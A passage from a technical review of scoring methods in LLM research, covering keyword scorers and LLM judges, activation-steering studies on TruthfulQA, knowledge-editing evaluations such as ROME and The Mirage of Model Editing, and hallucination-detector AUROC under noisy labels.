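| "It is Canberra." | correct | correct | 0.50 |
| "I'm not sure, but it is Canberra." | correct | correct | 0.25 |
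| "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra." | wrong | correct | 0.40 |
| (blank) | wrong | wrong | 0.00 |

Contains matching ignores the hedge, which is an advantage over GPT-4o. But it also ignores the extra guesses, just as it ignored the "not" in the table of six replies. Token F1 with a cut-off of 0.3 is worse because it rejects the hedged answer and accepts the list. Exact match rejects all four replies.

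These keyword scorers also handle paraphrases poorly. For one question in the uncertainty study, about when jelly beans became associated with Easter, the reference answer is "1930s". People accepted "early 20th century", but none of these scorers would.

Keyword scorers avoid several weaknesses of language-model judges. They apply a false reference answer in the same way as a true one, have no bias toward a related model's answers, and change only when someone changes the code. They always give the same text the same mark, so their test-retest reliability is perfect. This doesn't make the marks valid, and it applies only to identical text. If a model answers "the FBI" in one run and "the Federal Bureau of Investigation" in the next, the mark can change although the answer has not.

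### Which errors average out

If a judge flips 5% of its verdicts at random in each condition, the flips add a standard error of about 1 percentage point to the measured difference on 1,000 questions, but only about 0.3 points on 10,000. They also shrink the difference by a tenth, so a true gain of 5 points appears as 4.5 however many questions there are. Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces both effects. Replication "sharpens a biased number", in Sunkavalli's words, because it does not correct errors that the judge makes every time.

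Some scoring errors must be handled through an experiment's design, because a larger experiment does not remove them. Errors tied to a particular question, such as a missing alias or a wrong reference answer, do not average out of a model's accuracy, but they mostly cancel in a comparison if the model gives the same answer in both conditions. Position bias cancels when the judge sees the answers in both orders, and a change of version does no harm if it affects both conditions equally.

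Adding more questions does not remove scoring errors that vary with the treatment. If steering makes a model hedge, GPT-4o's loss of 17 points remains even with 100,000 questions. A keyword scorer's errors also remain when steering produces more paraphrases, denials or lists of guesses.

Researchers can check for this by altering answers themselves. They take several hundred unsteered answers, add the hedges, length or formatting that steering seems to produce, and score both versions. People only need to check that the edits didn't change the facts, which is quicker than marking every answer. If the facts are unchanged, any net change in the score is the scorer's error. If 10% of verdicts change, 200 answers give that error to within about ±4.4 percentage points, and 1,000 answers to within about ±2. The estimate may be off if steering also changes answers in ways the edits don't reproduce.

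## Steering experiments on truthfulness

Steering can change how a model writes as well as what it claims, which makes the results hard to score. For example, when asked "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, a common misconception. After steering, a model might reply that nothing much happens, that it has no comment, or that opinions on arthritis differ, or it might just repeat the word "knuckles". Only the first reply is correct, but a scorer that checks only for false claims would count all four as improvements. Steering may also make a correct answer longer or more hesitant, and some judges then reject it.

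### TruthfulQA and its judge

The knuckles question comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark that many steering experiments use. It has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is irrelevant, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. A model that always said "No comment" would be 100% truthful and 0% informative.

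People marked the answers in the original study. As a cheaper substitute, Lin and colleagues created GPT-judge by training a GPT-3 model on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had marked true or false. They trained a similar model to mark informativeness. GPT-judge receives only the question and the answer, so it relies on what it learned about these 817 questions in training. Its marks matched people's on 90–96% of answers from models whose answers were not in its training data.

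OpenAI later withdrew Curie, the GPT-3 model behind GPT-judge. The Allen Institute for AI noted the withdrawal in February 2024 on the page *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B* and released two replacement judges based on Llama 2. Researchers can no longer rescore old answers with the original judge, so a 2023 score and a newer one may differ partly because the judge changed.

### Inference-time intervention

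*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA both to find a steering direction and to test it. The method works on attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information between words.

1. They paired each question with its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs.
2. They ran each pair through the model and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token.
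3. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true pairs from false ones. The best probe was right on 83.3% of the pairs held back from training.
4. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main experiment. For each one, they calculated the direction θ from its average output on false pairs to its average output on true pairs.
5. While the model wrote an answer, they added α × σ × θ to the output of each selected head at every token. Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength.

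The table shows results for three models, written as unsteered → steered. Li and colleagues' main score is the truthful score multiplied by the informative score, so dividing it by the truthful score gives the informative share.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Product | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
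| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The gains in truthfulness are too large to come from scoring error alone. If steering had left LLaMA's accuracy unchanged, GPT-judge would have had to mark an extra 26% of the false answers as true to raise the score by 17.5 points. Li and colleagues also had people score LLaMA's answers without telling them which were steered. Compared with their scores, GPT-judge slightly overstated truthfulness and understated informativeness, but Li and colleagues saw no sign of bias towards steered answers.

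Part of LLaMA's gain may come from declining to answer. The share of uninformative answers rose by about 8 points, and if all of those replaced false answers, only about 10 of the 17.5 points came from answers that were both truthful and informative. The product of the truthful and informative shares rose by 13 points because it does not equal the share of answers that are both. Stronger steering made the model say "I have no comment" more often. Declining explains almost none of Alpaca's gain, since its answers stayed informative.

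The model cannot decline to answer on the multiple-choice measure, because it writes nothing. A question counts as correct if the listed answer with the highest probability is true, and LLaMA gained only 0.2 points on this measure. Li and colleagues also used two other datasets to compare the probability of the real answer with that of a plausible false answer from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, but these results do not show that the steered model would write more correct answers.

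As a control, the researchers also steered LLaMA in random directions. This raised truthfulness only from 31.6% to 32.3%, while the truthful direction raised it to 45.1% in the same test. Both used an α of 20, but α multiplies the spread of activations along each direction, so the steering vectors may have differed in length. The random directions also changed the model's next-word predictions much less, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02, compared with 0.27 for the truthful direction. The control rules out the possibility that any small disturbance would produce the same gain, but it doesn't show what an equally disruptive random direction would have done.

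### Multiple-choice gains without better answers

Some later studies still measure truthfulness without generating text. *Steer2Edit* (2026), for example, reports how often a model gives the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. This can show a change in preference between two fixed answers, but it doesn't show whether a model writing freely would decline, hedge or make a different mistake.

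A Google DeepMind team found that steering Gemini 1.5 could raise its multiple-choice accuracy while making its free-text answers worse. The researchers trained a vector on 256 TruthfulQA questions to favour the correct multiple-choice answer. With the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16%, and the steered model won 56.6% of free-text comparisons judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the second version, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 75% to 92.6%, but free-text answers became slightly worse. The team confirmed this decline by rating pairs of answers without knowing which was steered. Putting 256 example questions in the prompt instead of steering gave a higher accuracy of 95%.

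The team also traced an apparent improvement on another test, HaluEval, to labels that marked the wrong answers as correct. They concluded that the vector may have exploited simple patterns in TruthfulQA's answer options.

In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, a replication on the small model Gemma 3 4B, Nguyen found that inference-time intervention raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by 6.3 points. On SimpleQA, which uses free-text answers, the steered model replaced wrong answers with hedges and refusals. Steering only the first three tokens of each answer kept 90% of the multiple-choice gain and reduced the hedging, but accuracy on SimpleQA remained poor. Nguyen concludes that the steering direction represents uncertainty more than factual recall. Under TruthfulQA's rules, replacing errors with refusals would count as a gain in truthfulness.

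Some free-text results are positive. *REAL* (2025), which proposes a better way to choose the heads to steer, used GPT-5-mini to judge answers to TruthfulQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers judged truthful rose from 57.5% to 80.6%, and the share judged informative rose from 25.8% to 39.8%. More refusals would have lowered the informative share, so they probably don't explain the gain in truthfulness.

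A steering direction can also have opposite effects on multiple-choice and written answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on two Llama-2 models. The hallucination direction had the intended effect on both kinds of answer. The refusal direction strongly raised the multiple-choice score but had no clear effect on written answers. The sycophancy direction lowered the multiple-choice score but made written answers more sycophantic.

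The same kind of steering was less reliable in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026). The average hallucination score of written answers was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. If the direction controlled hallucination, reversing it should have lowered the score. The score rose both ways, which suggests that steering disrupted the model.

### Steering towards a letter

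A multiple-choice gain can come from a preference for an answer letter. Gao and colleagues built a steering direction from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They kept the direction fixed and changed what the letters meant. If steering had moved the model towards "expected", it should have favoured the new letter for "expected".

When the answer letters were given new meanings, the steering effect mostly stayed with the old letters. The researchers measured how much steering favoured the target over its opposite, in log-probability, after subtracting the effect of random directions. With the original letters, the effect was 4.63. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the effect on the old letters was still 3.00, while the effect on the intended meanings was −0.33. The effect on the old letters was larger than the effect on the intended meanings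 under all five new assignments. A version of inference-time intervention gave the same overall pattern in three models.

Steering did follow the meaning in another dataset on social norms, and in one of the four models it often did so on other datasets too. None of these tasks tests factual accuracy, but truthfulness experiments can use the same format. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), steering towards truthfulness counts as successful if the model picks the true answer from options A and B. Changing the letters, as Gao and colleagues did, would show whether that success depends on the letters. Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test avoids this problem because it compares whole answers.

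### Tuning on the scorer

In *Fusion Steering*, Chang and Yasin (2025) tuned their steering with one scorer and evaluated it with three. They took 260 SimpleQA questions for which an LLM judge had marked Gemma-2-2B's answers wrong. For each question, they recorded the model's activations while it read the correct answer and an explanation, then added those activations when it answered the question alone. They tuned the steering strength for each question, mainly on token overlap with the correct answer.

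| Condition | Token overlap of 0.5 or more | Combined score of 0.6 or more | Correct under a SimpleQA-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Same strength in all layers | 37.3% | 16.2% | 9.2% |
| Separate strengths for early, middle and late layers | 43.5% | 25.4% | 13.1% |

The combined score averages token overlap with an LLM judge's grade from 1 to 5. One question was in which episode of a reality show a contestant named Vince entered the game. The correct answer was 7, but the model with separate steering strengths wrote "77777", which got the lowest grade. Chang and Yasin use this reply to illustrate how steering can increase overlap while making the text incoherent.

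Steering also made the overlap scorer less reliable. If the strict judge in the last column was right, all 260 unsteered answers were wrong and overlap accepted 53 of them, for a specificity of 0.80. With separate strengths, the judge accepted 34 answers and overlap accepted 113, so overlap accepted at least 79 of the 226 wrong answers and its specificity fell to 0.65 or lower. Tuning on overlap probably made this unequal scorer error worse by selecting settings with high overlap scores.

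The strict result of 13.1% has a Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 18%. Chang and Yasin did no significance tests because the model's output was deterministic, but the result could still vary with the choice of questions. The result shows that activations can sometimes carry an answer from one prompt to another, but not that the model had already learned the answers, since the activations used for steering contained them.

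The experiment kept only questions that the model got wrong, so it could detect answers that steering corrected but not answers that steering made wrong. The TriviaQA test in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* has the same limitation, since it counts a success when steering replaces a wrong answer with the expected one. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) warns that steering every answer with equal strength may turn correct answers wrong. Researchers can detect this only if they include questions that the unsteered model got right.

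### Incoherent answers

Strong steering can make a model repeat words endlessly, and a correctness score for such text means little. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained models on either correct or incorrect answers and calculated the direction between their activations. Adding this direction to a model trained on correct answers should have made it answer wrongly more often. Each condition used 60 TruthfulQA questions, and a program marked an answer wrong if its embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, was closer to that of a false reference answer than to that of a true one.

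With 60 questions, the standard error of each error rate was about 6.5 percentage points. In six of seven runs, the error rates under the strongest steering in each direction differed by 5 points or less. For Llama 3.1 8B, they differed by 25 points, too much to attribute to noise alone. But the error rate rose from 53% to about 80% whether Zolfaghari added or subtracted a vector as long as a typical activation. Most of the steered Llama answers that Zolfaghari read were repeated fragments. The program could still match this text to the nearest reference answer, but the match was little evidence of what the model believed. Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion from the experiment.

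Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, steered models to explain science to particular groups, such as game developers. They scored the factuality of answers to 97 questions with FActScore and gave incoherent text a score of zero. For one Qwen model, the average score was 0.32 with prompting alone, 0.26 with their method and 0.13 with an older steering method.

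Because broken text scores zero, a lower average can reflect incoherence as well as false claims. The average would also have fallen from 0.32 to 0.26 if the new method had made 18% of the explanations unreadable and left the rest unchanged. FActScore may also penalise the intended change in style, because the Wikipedia page about DNA would not support a true remark about game code. Nine experts found the steered explanations less plausible, with average ratings of 4.6 out of 5 for prompting, 3.9 for the new method and 2.8 for the older one. These ratings support a real loss of quality, though experts would also rate incoherent text as implausible.

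Removing incoherent answers can introduce bias too. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared answers in sets of three, one each under negative, zero and positive steering, and dropped 12 of the 288 sets because the model never stopped writing in one of the conditions. Five of these failures occurred under positive hallucination steering, so removing them excludes some of the treatment's worst effects.

Some failures are purely technical. In another of Nguyen's experiments, the model stopped replying with a letter when it received a strong intervention, and the program counted the missing letters as resistance to false information. When Nguyen matched the written replies to the options, the model followed the false information more often than before.

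### How well researchers checked their judges

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models correct themselves when steering pushes them off topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response into attempts and scored how well each attempt addressed the question. In 3.8% of responses, Llama restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

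Four other LLM judges regraded 1,000 responses. The judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt, and all five found the most self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B. The main result therefore does not depend on one particular judge, but LLM judges can share errors, so their agreement does not show that human graders would agree with them.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery without an explicit restart. A person rated 40 responses without seeing the judge's scores, and gave an average of only 3.3 to those the judge had scored 8 or more out of 10. The judge had counted as recoveries some responses that were never off topic and some in other languages. The researchers did not use this judge for any quantitative claim.

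Gao and colleagues checked their judges more directly, by having people score 180 of the 918 written responses without knowing which condition each came from. The sample covered every combination of model, behaviour and steering strength. The weighted kappa between judges and people was 0.93. In a post on the forum LessWrong, jannallenberger reports that three results about steering text towards a topic changed with a different grader. However, jannallenberger checked neither grader against people, and moderators rejected the post.

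### Forgotten facts or unspoken ones

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, shows why researchers need to separate wrong answers from refusals. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts that were too recent for it to have already learned. Its accuracy on rephrased questions about these facts rose from 6% to 93%, but it also invented more facts. The researchers tried to prevent this by steering the model either while it answered or during training (preventative steering).

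Both methods brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100. Steering the model while it answered reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%, but preventative steering reduced it only to 79%. Errors by the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The researchers suggest that steering the model while it answers makes it retain the new facts less well. But this kind of steering does not change the stored weights, so switching it off should restore the original 93% accuracy. The model may have declined to answer, hedged or made mistakes, and a judge that checks only whether an answer matches the fact would mark all of these as failures. Counting refusals separately would help to distinguish them.

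The hallucination score came from 10 completions for each of only 20 questions, so it is weak evidence about hallucination in general.

### Separating knowledge from style

The first control is to steer with a random vector. Researchers scale it to the length of the steering vector and add it at the same layers and tokens. Because one random vector may have an unusual effect, they repeat this with several. Gao and colleagues used five and subtracted the average effect. If these change the model's predictions much less than the steering vector does, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, researchers can also increase the random vectors' strength until the disruption is similar.

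A random-direction control shows whether an effect is specific to the chosen direction, but the effect may still be a change in style. Nguyen steered a random set of heads and concluded that the failure on SimpleQA was specific to the truthfulness direction.

Comparing the answers to each question reveals more. In this invented example, a model answers 400 questions correctly and 600 wrongly. Researchers then steer it with either a truthfulness vector or a random vector of the same length.

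| Change from the unsteered answer | Truthfulness vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to correct | 50 | 55 |
| Correct to wrong | 45 | 50 |
| Wrong to declined | 150 | 10 |
| Correct to declined | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong to incoherent | 10 | 10 |
| Correct to incoherent | 10 | 10 |

If declined answers count as truthful, the truthfulness vector raises truthfulness from 40% to 54.5%, while the random vector raises it to only 40.5%. The effect is specific to the chosen direction, but the truthfulness vector corrects no more wrong answers than the random one does. With the truthfulness vector, the model declines to answer more often, and its accuracy falls from 40% to 34.5%.

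Researchers need to check coherence separately before anyone marks correctness. People or a separate judge can count replies that are repetitive, unfinished, empty or in the wrong format, without knowing which condition produced them. These replies should stay in the total as a separate category, as in the table. Researchers can also report accuracy on only the questions for which both replies are coherent, but this figure leaves out any damage that made a reply unreadable.

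Researchers need to measure the scorer's sensitivity and specificity separately for steered and unsteered answers, at each steering strength they report. In *Fusion Steering*, if the strict judge was right, token overlap marked 20% of the wrong answers as correct before steering and at least 35% afterwards. A single error rate for both conditions would have hidden that increase.

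## Experiments that edit stored facts

Unlike steering, knowledge editing changes the model's weights, so the model gives a different answer from then on, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. False answers like this are useful because the model cannot have learned them in training. Researchers use edits to test theories about where models store facts, and they also hope to use them to correct outdated answers without retraining.

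For several years, editing studies reported success rates close to 100%. Most of these rates came from tests in which the model never had to write a whole answer by itself.

### ROME and its probability test

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They first looked for the place where a model stores a fact:

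1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually made it lose the answer "Seattle".
3. They repeated the noisy run, restored one recorded activation at a time, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of the effect came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately.

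ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a memory that turns a key (a vector for the subject) into a value (a vector for what the model recalls about it). The researcher computes the subject's key k, searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix so that k produces v:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C summarises the keys found in a sample of Wikipedia text, which helps the update disturb other facts as little as possible. Λ is a vector proportional to the difference between v and the matrix's output before the update.

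To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. Their Efficacy Score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The Paraphrase Score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The Neighborhood Score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0% on efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrase and 75.4% on neighborhood. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored 100% on efficacy, but only 40.4% on neighborhood.

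Like the log-probabilities discussed earlier, these scores can improve without changing what the model writes, for instance if the new answer rises to 3% and the old one falls to 2%. After ROME's edits, the new answer led by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompts, so these were not near-ties. The problem is more serious for MEND, a rival method, on reworded prompts, where the new answer was more probable than the old one 65.4% of the time but led by only 12.2 points on average.

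Meng and colleagues also asked fifteen volunteers to compare passages generated by models with 50 different edits. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact as they were to choose text from a restricted form of fine-tuning. They found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference the automatic measures had not detected. The Efficacy Score is still used, for example in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026).

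### Teacher forcing on a three-token answer

Many later studies score each token of the new answer by teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. The program gives the model the question plus the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. Suppose a researcher edits a model to name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, and treat each word as one token:

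| Step | Text given to the model | Most probable next token | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | Marie | wrong |
| 2 | the question + "Wilhelm" | Conrad | right |
| 3 | the question + "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | right |

The token-match score is 2/3, or 67%. Without forcing, the same model would begin with "Marie", probably continue with "Curie", and get no credit. Forcing replaces the wrong first token with the correct one before step 2, and after "Wilhelm Conrad" the last token is easy to guess even without the edit.

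The forced score is the average accuracy of the three steps across many questions, while a complete answer requires all three to be right. If the first token is right half the time and the others are always right, the forced score is 83%, but the model can write the full answer for only 50% of the questions. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the forced score is 90%, but the model can write the full answer for only 73%. Forcing also ends the answer after exactly three tokens, so the score leaves out anything the model would have added.

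In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much credit a model gets this way without knowing the answer. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common editing dataset. An LLM judge found that the model's own answers agreed with the reference on about a third of them. Forced token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so it barely distinguished facts the model knew from facts it did not.

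### The Mirage of Model Editing

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how well edited models perform when they write their own answers. They built a dataset, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and used it alongside ZsRE and CounterFact. On QAEdit, they edited the model only on questions it had first answered wrongly, and applied each edit separately to the original model.

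They compared six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, though MEND did not run on Llama-3-8b. The other methods were restricted fine-tuning (FT-M), a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, which extends ROME, and GRACE and WISE, which keep edits in added memory. The old test gave the model only the question, used teacher forcing, cut the answer to the reference's length, and scored it by matching tokens. The new test put an instruction before the question, let the model write until it produced a stop token, and had GPT-4o-mini mark the answer.

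| Dataset | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

The drop on the two older datasets shows that harder questions were not the main cause. The paper's main comparison is between an average over three models (about 96%) and a result for Llama-2 alone (38.5%). The figures for Llama-2 alone on QAEdit are 96.8% and 38.5%, so the conclusion still holds.

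Results differed widely between methods. On Llama-2, FT-M kept 61.1% and ROME 58.5%, while GRACE fell from 98.3% to 1.2%. In the new test, ROME still succeeded on 84% to 88% of edits from CounterFact, the dataset made for it.

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, as someone keeping a model up to date might. Success on QAEdit in the new test then averaged 9.3% across methods. FT-M reached 40.5%, and the others averaged about 3%.

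### How much of the fall came from the scorer

The new test changed four things at once. To separate their effects, Yang and colleagues ran further tests on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions and every method except MEND. The table shows their results averaged over the five methods, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | With an instruction | Bare question |
|---|---|---|
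| Old test | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Add the instruction | 80.5% | – |
| Let the model generate freely | 61.3% | 93.1% |
| Replace token matching with the judge | 54.5% | 90.6% |
| Let the model stop by itself | 34.4% | 29.8% |

With the instruction, input format accounts for 17 points of the fall, free generation for 19, the scorer for 7 and the stopping rule for 20. With the bare question, free generation accounts for only 4 points, the scorer for 2.5 and the stopping rule for 61. The effect of each change depends on the others, so no single set of shares is correct. Much of the input effect comes from GRACE, because the instruction alone cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%. The same step lowered the other methods' scores by about 6 points.

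Changing the scorer had the smallest effect in both columns. That step compares token matching, which gives partial credit, with a judge that gives none, on the same short text. It does not compare the judge with contains matching or show which scorer was right, because Yang and colleagues report that human checks favoured the judge over exact match but give no agreement figures. Most of the paper's evidence therefore concerns what the model had to write, and applies whether a program or a judge marks the answer.

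The stopping rule is a partial exception, because how much it lowers the score depends on how the scorer treats extra text. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times over, and another gave the end of April Fools' Day as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Contains matching would accept both replies. The judge, whose prompt is adapted from SimpleQA's, is explicitly instructed to mark repeated answers wrong. Endless repetition is a fault, but it is not evidence that the edit failed to store the fact. The paper does not break the failures down into repetition, irrelevant additions and contradictions, so the share that reflects missing knowledge is unknown.

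CounterFact adds another risk because its judge has to accept false statements, and GPT-4o often failed to do this in the tests by Lee and colleagues described earlier. GPT-4o-mini gave its highest scores on CounterFact, so it cannot have rejected most of the false answers, but it may have rejected some.

### Exact match and a judge on edited models

Later studies have adopted parts of the new test. *EtCon* (2025), which proposes another editing method, lets the model write until its stop token and has an LLM judge grade the full text. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report both forced and free scores after a long series of edits. For AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, success on the edited prompts fell from 91.2% to 60.4% on Llama-3.1 and from 98.6% to 20.1% on Qwen2.5.

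In a few of their comparisons the free score is higher, such as 51.4% against 49.7% for AlphaEdit on reworded questions. Forcing alone cannot explain this, because a model that always picks the most probable token and begins its reply with the full correct answer will also predict every token correctly under forcing. Some other difference must be involved, such as a free-text scorer that accepts an answer that appears later in the reply.

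*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about scorers because it reports both exact-match and LLM-judge scores for freely written answers. The researchers made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct using facts from ZsRE. The last column comes from a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Forced match | Free, exact match | Free, LLM judge | Chose the new answer |
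|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

RLEdit raised accuracy by 54 points under exact match but by only 25 under the judge. The judge scored the unedited model higher than exact match did and the edited model lower, so scoring errors seem to have affected the two models differently. Exact match probably rejected the unedited model's wordier correct answers, while the judge, which used Yang and colleagues' prompt, probably penalised text that the edited model added after a correct answer. Without human marks, nobody can tell which gain is closer to the truth.

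Gu and colleagues argue that the judge's task is a source of bias. The new answer is usually shorter than five tokens, but the output can run to 512, so the judge has to find the answer and decide whether the rest of the text matters. They cite earlier work on judges' biases and do not measure the effect themselves. The stopping-rule results above are consistent with their claim, but the longer outputs also contained real errors. A direct test would have people mark the first answer in each output, then give the judge the same outputs cut at several lengths.

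### Surface compliance

Gu and colleagues' main objection is that exact match and judges both check only whether the edited model writes the new answer, which it might do while still retaining the old one. They therefore asked the model to choose between its original answer and the new one, in some tests with "I am uncertain" as a third option. They use the term "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer when responding freely but does not choose it in this test. The gap between writing the new answer and choosing it was widest for models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit, which chose it only slightly more often than the unedited model did.

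The edits were also easy to override. When the prompt included a passage supporting the original answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, down from 79.4% without the passage. For the unedited model, the same kind of passage lowered the figure from 33.7% to 14.0%.

These results show that an edit may not carry over to another format. They are weaker evidence that the old belief survives in the weights. The multiple-choice prompt displays the old answer, which may make the model more likely to choose it, and models can favour particular letters, as the steering experiments showed. Gu and colleagues checked whether the order of the options mattered, but their published check covers only the unedited model. They tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one dataset.

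### Measuring side effects

An edit should leave unrelated facts unchanged, which researchers call specificity or locality. They usually test this by applying forced token accuracy or the Neighborhood Score to questions about other facts. Liu and colleagues tested whether these measures detect damage. They made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the strength of its built-in constraint on side effects by a factor of 10,000. They also measured how often the most probable token after an unrelated question stayed the same.

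| Measure on unrelated questions | Unedited | Strongest constraint | Weakest constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE: forced token accuracy | 38.5% | 39.4% | 42.9% |
| ZsRE: same most probable token | 100% | 82.6% | 29.4% |
| CounterFact: true answer more probable | 89.3% | 89.7% | 87.1% |
| CounterFact: same most probable token | 100% | 95.4% | 74.1% |

On ZsRE, the weakest constraint changed the most probable next token for about 70% of unrelated questions, yet forced accuracy rose. The probability test is also lenient, since an unedited Llama-3 passed it on 81.2% of the CounterFact questions it could not answer correctly.

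Liu and colleagues propose measuring what share of the model's most probable tokens (the top one, five or ten) stays the same after an edit. This gives a fine-grained score and requires no reference answer. Their measures also ranked ten editing methods more consistently across the two datasets than the old measures did, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.10.

But as with log-probabilities, a different first token may reflect only a change of wording rather than a lost fact. The constraint also limits changes inside the model, so its strength should correlate more closely with a measure of change than with a measure of correctness. The new measure can show that an edit disturbed something, but researchers still have to score written answers to find out whether the model lost any facts.

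### Edits that work better in conversation

Free generation does not always make edits look worse. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether edited models could use a new fact in a further step of reasoning. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris has to say which country it is in. When these questions were posed in the usual way, with the model completing a sentence without a chance to reason, a Llama-3.1-8B edited with ROME gave the inserted answer ("Paris") a higher probability than the correct one ("France") in 32.6% of cases.

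They then asked the same edited models multi-step questions in ordinary chat messages, and an LLM judge rated how well each reply agreed with the new fact. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average rating was 55.0 for the model edited with ROME and 3.4 for the unedited one. Ye and colleagues report that the judge's ratings agreed closely with human ratings. Newer models often worked through the steps in writing, which a forced test of the final answer does not allow.

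The chat score and the completion score measure different things, so the difference between them does not measure any gain from free generation. The unedited model's low rating is a more useful comparison because the same judge rated both models in the same format.

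## Probes and hallucination detectors trained on scored answers

A hallucination detector scores how likely each of a model's answers is to be false. Some detectors are probes, which researchers train on the model's activations from answers labelled right or wrong. Others need no training because they use an existing signal, such as the probability the model assigned to the words in its answer. Researchers need labelled answers to test either kind, and the labels usually come from a keyword scorer or an LLM judge. Mistakes in those labels can therefore affect what a probe learns and how good any detector appears to be.

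### AUROC with imperfect labels

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of wrong answers the detector catches against the share of correct answers it flags by mistake, for every possible cut-off on the detector's score. The area equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

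Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. Half of its correct answers are long, and so are half of its wrong ones. Detector A uses some information about the model's knowledge, ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. Detector B flags long answers, so its true AUROC is 0.50. The table shows what a researcher would measure with four sets of labels.

| Labels | Detector A | Detector B (length only) |
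|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 50 correct and 50 wrong answers mislabelled at random | 0.74 | 0.50 |
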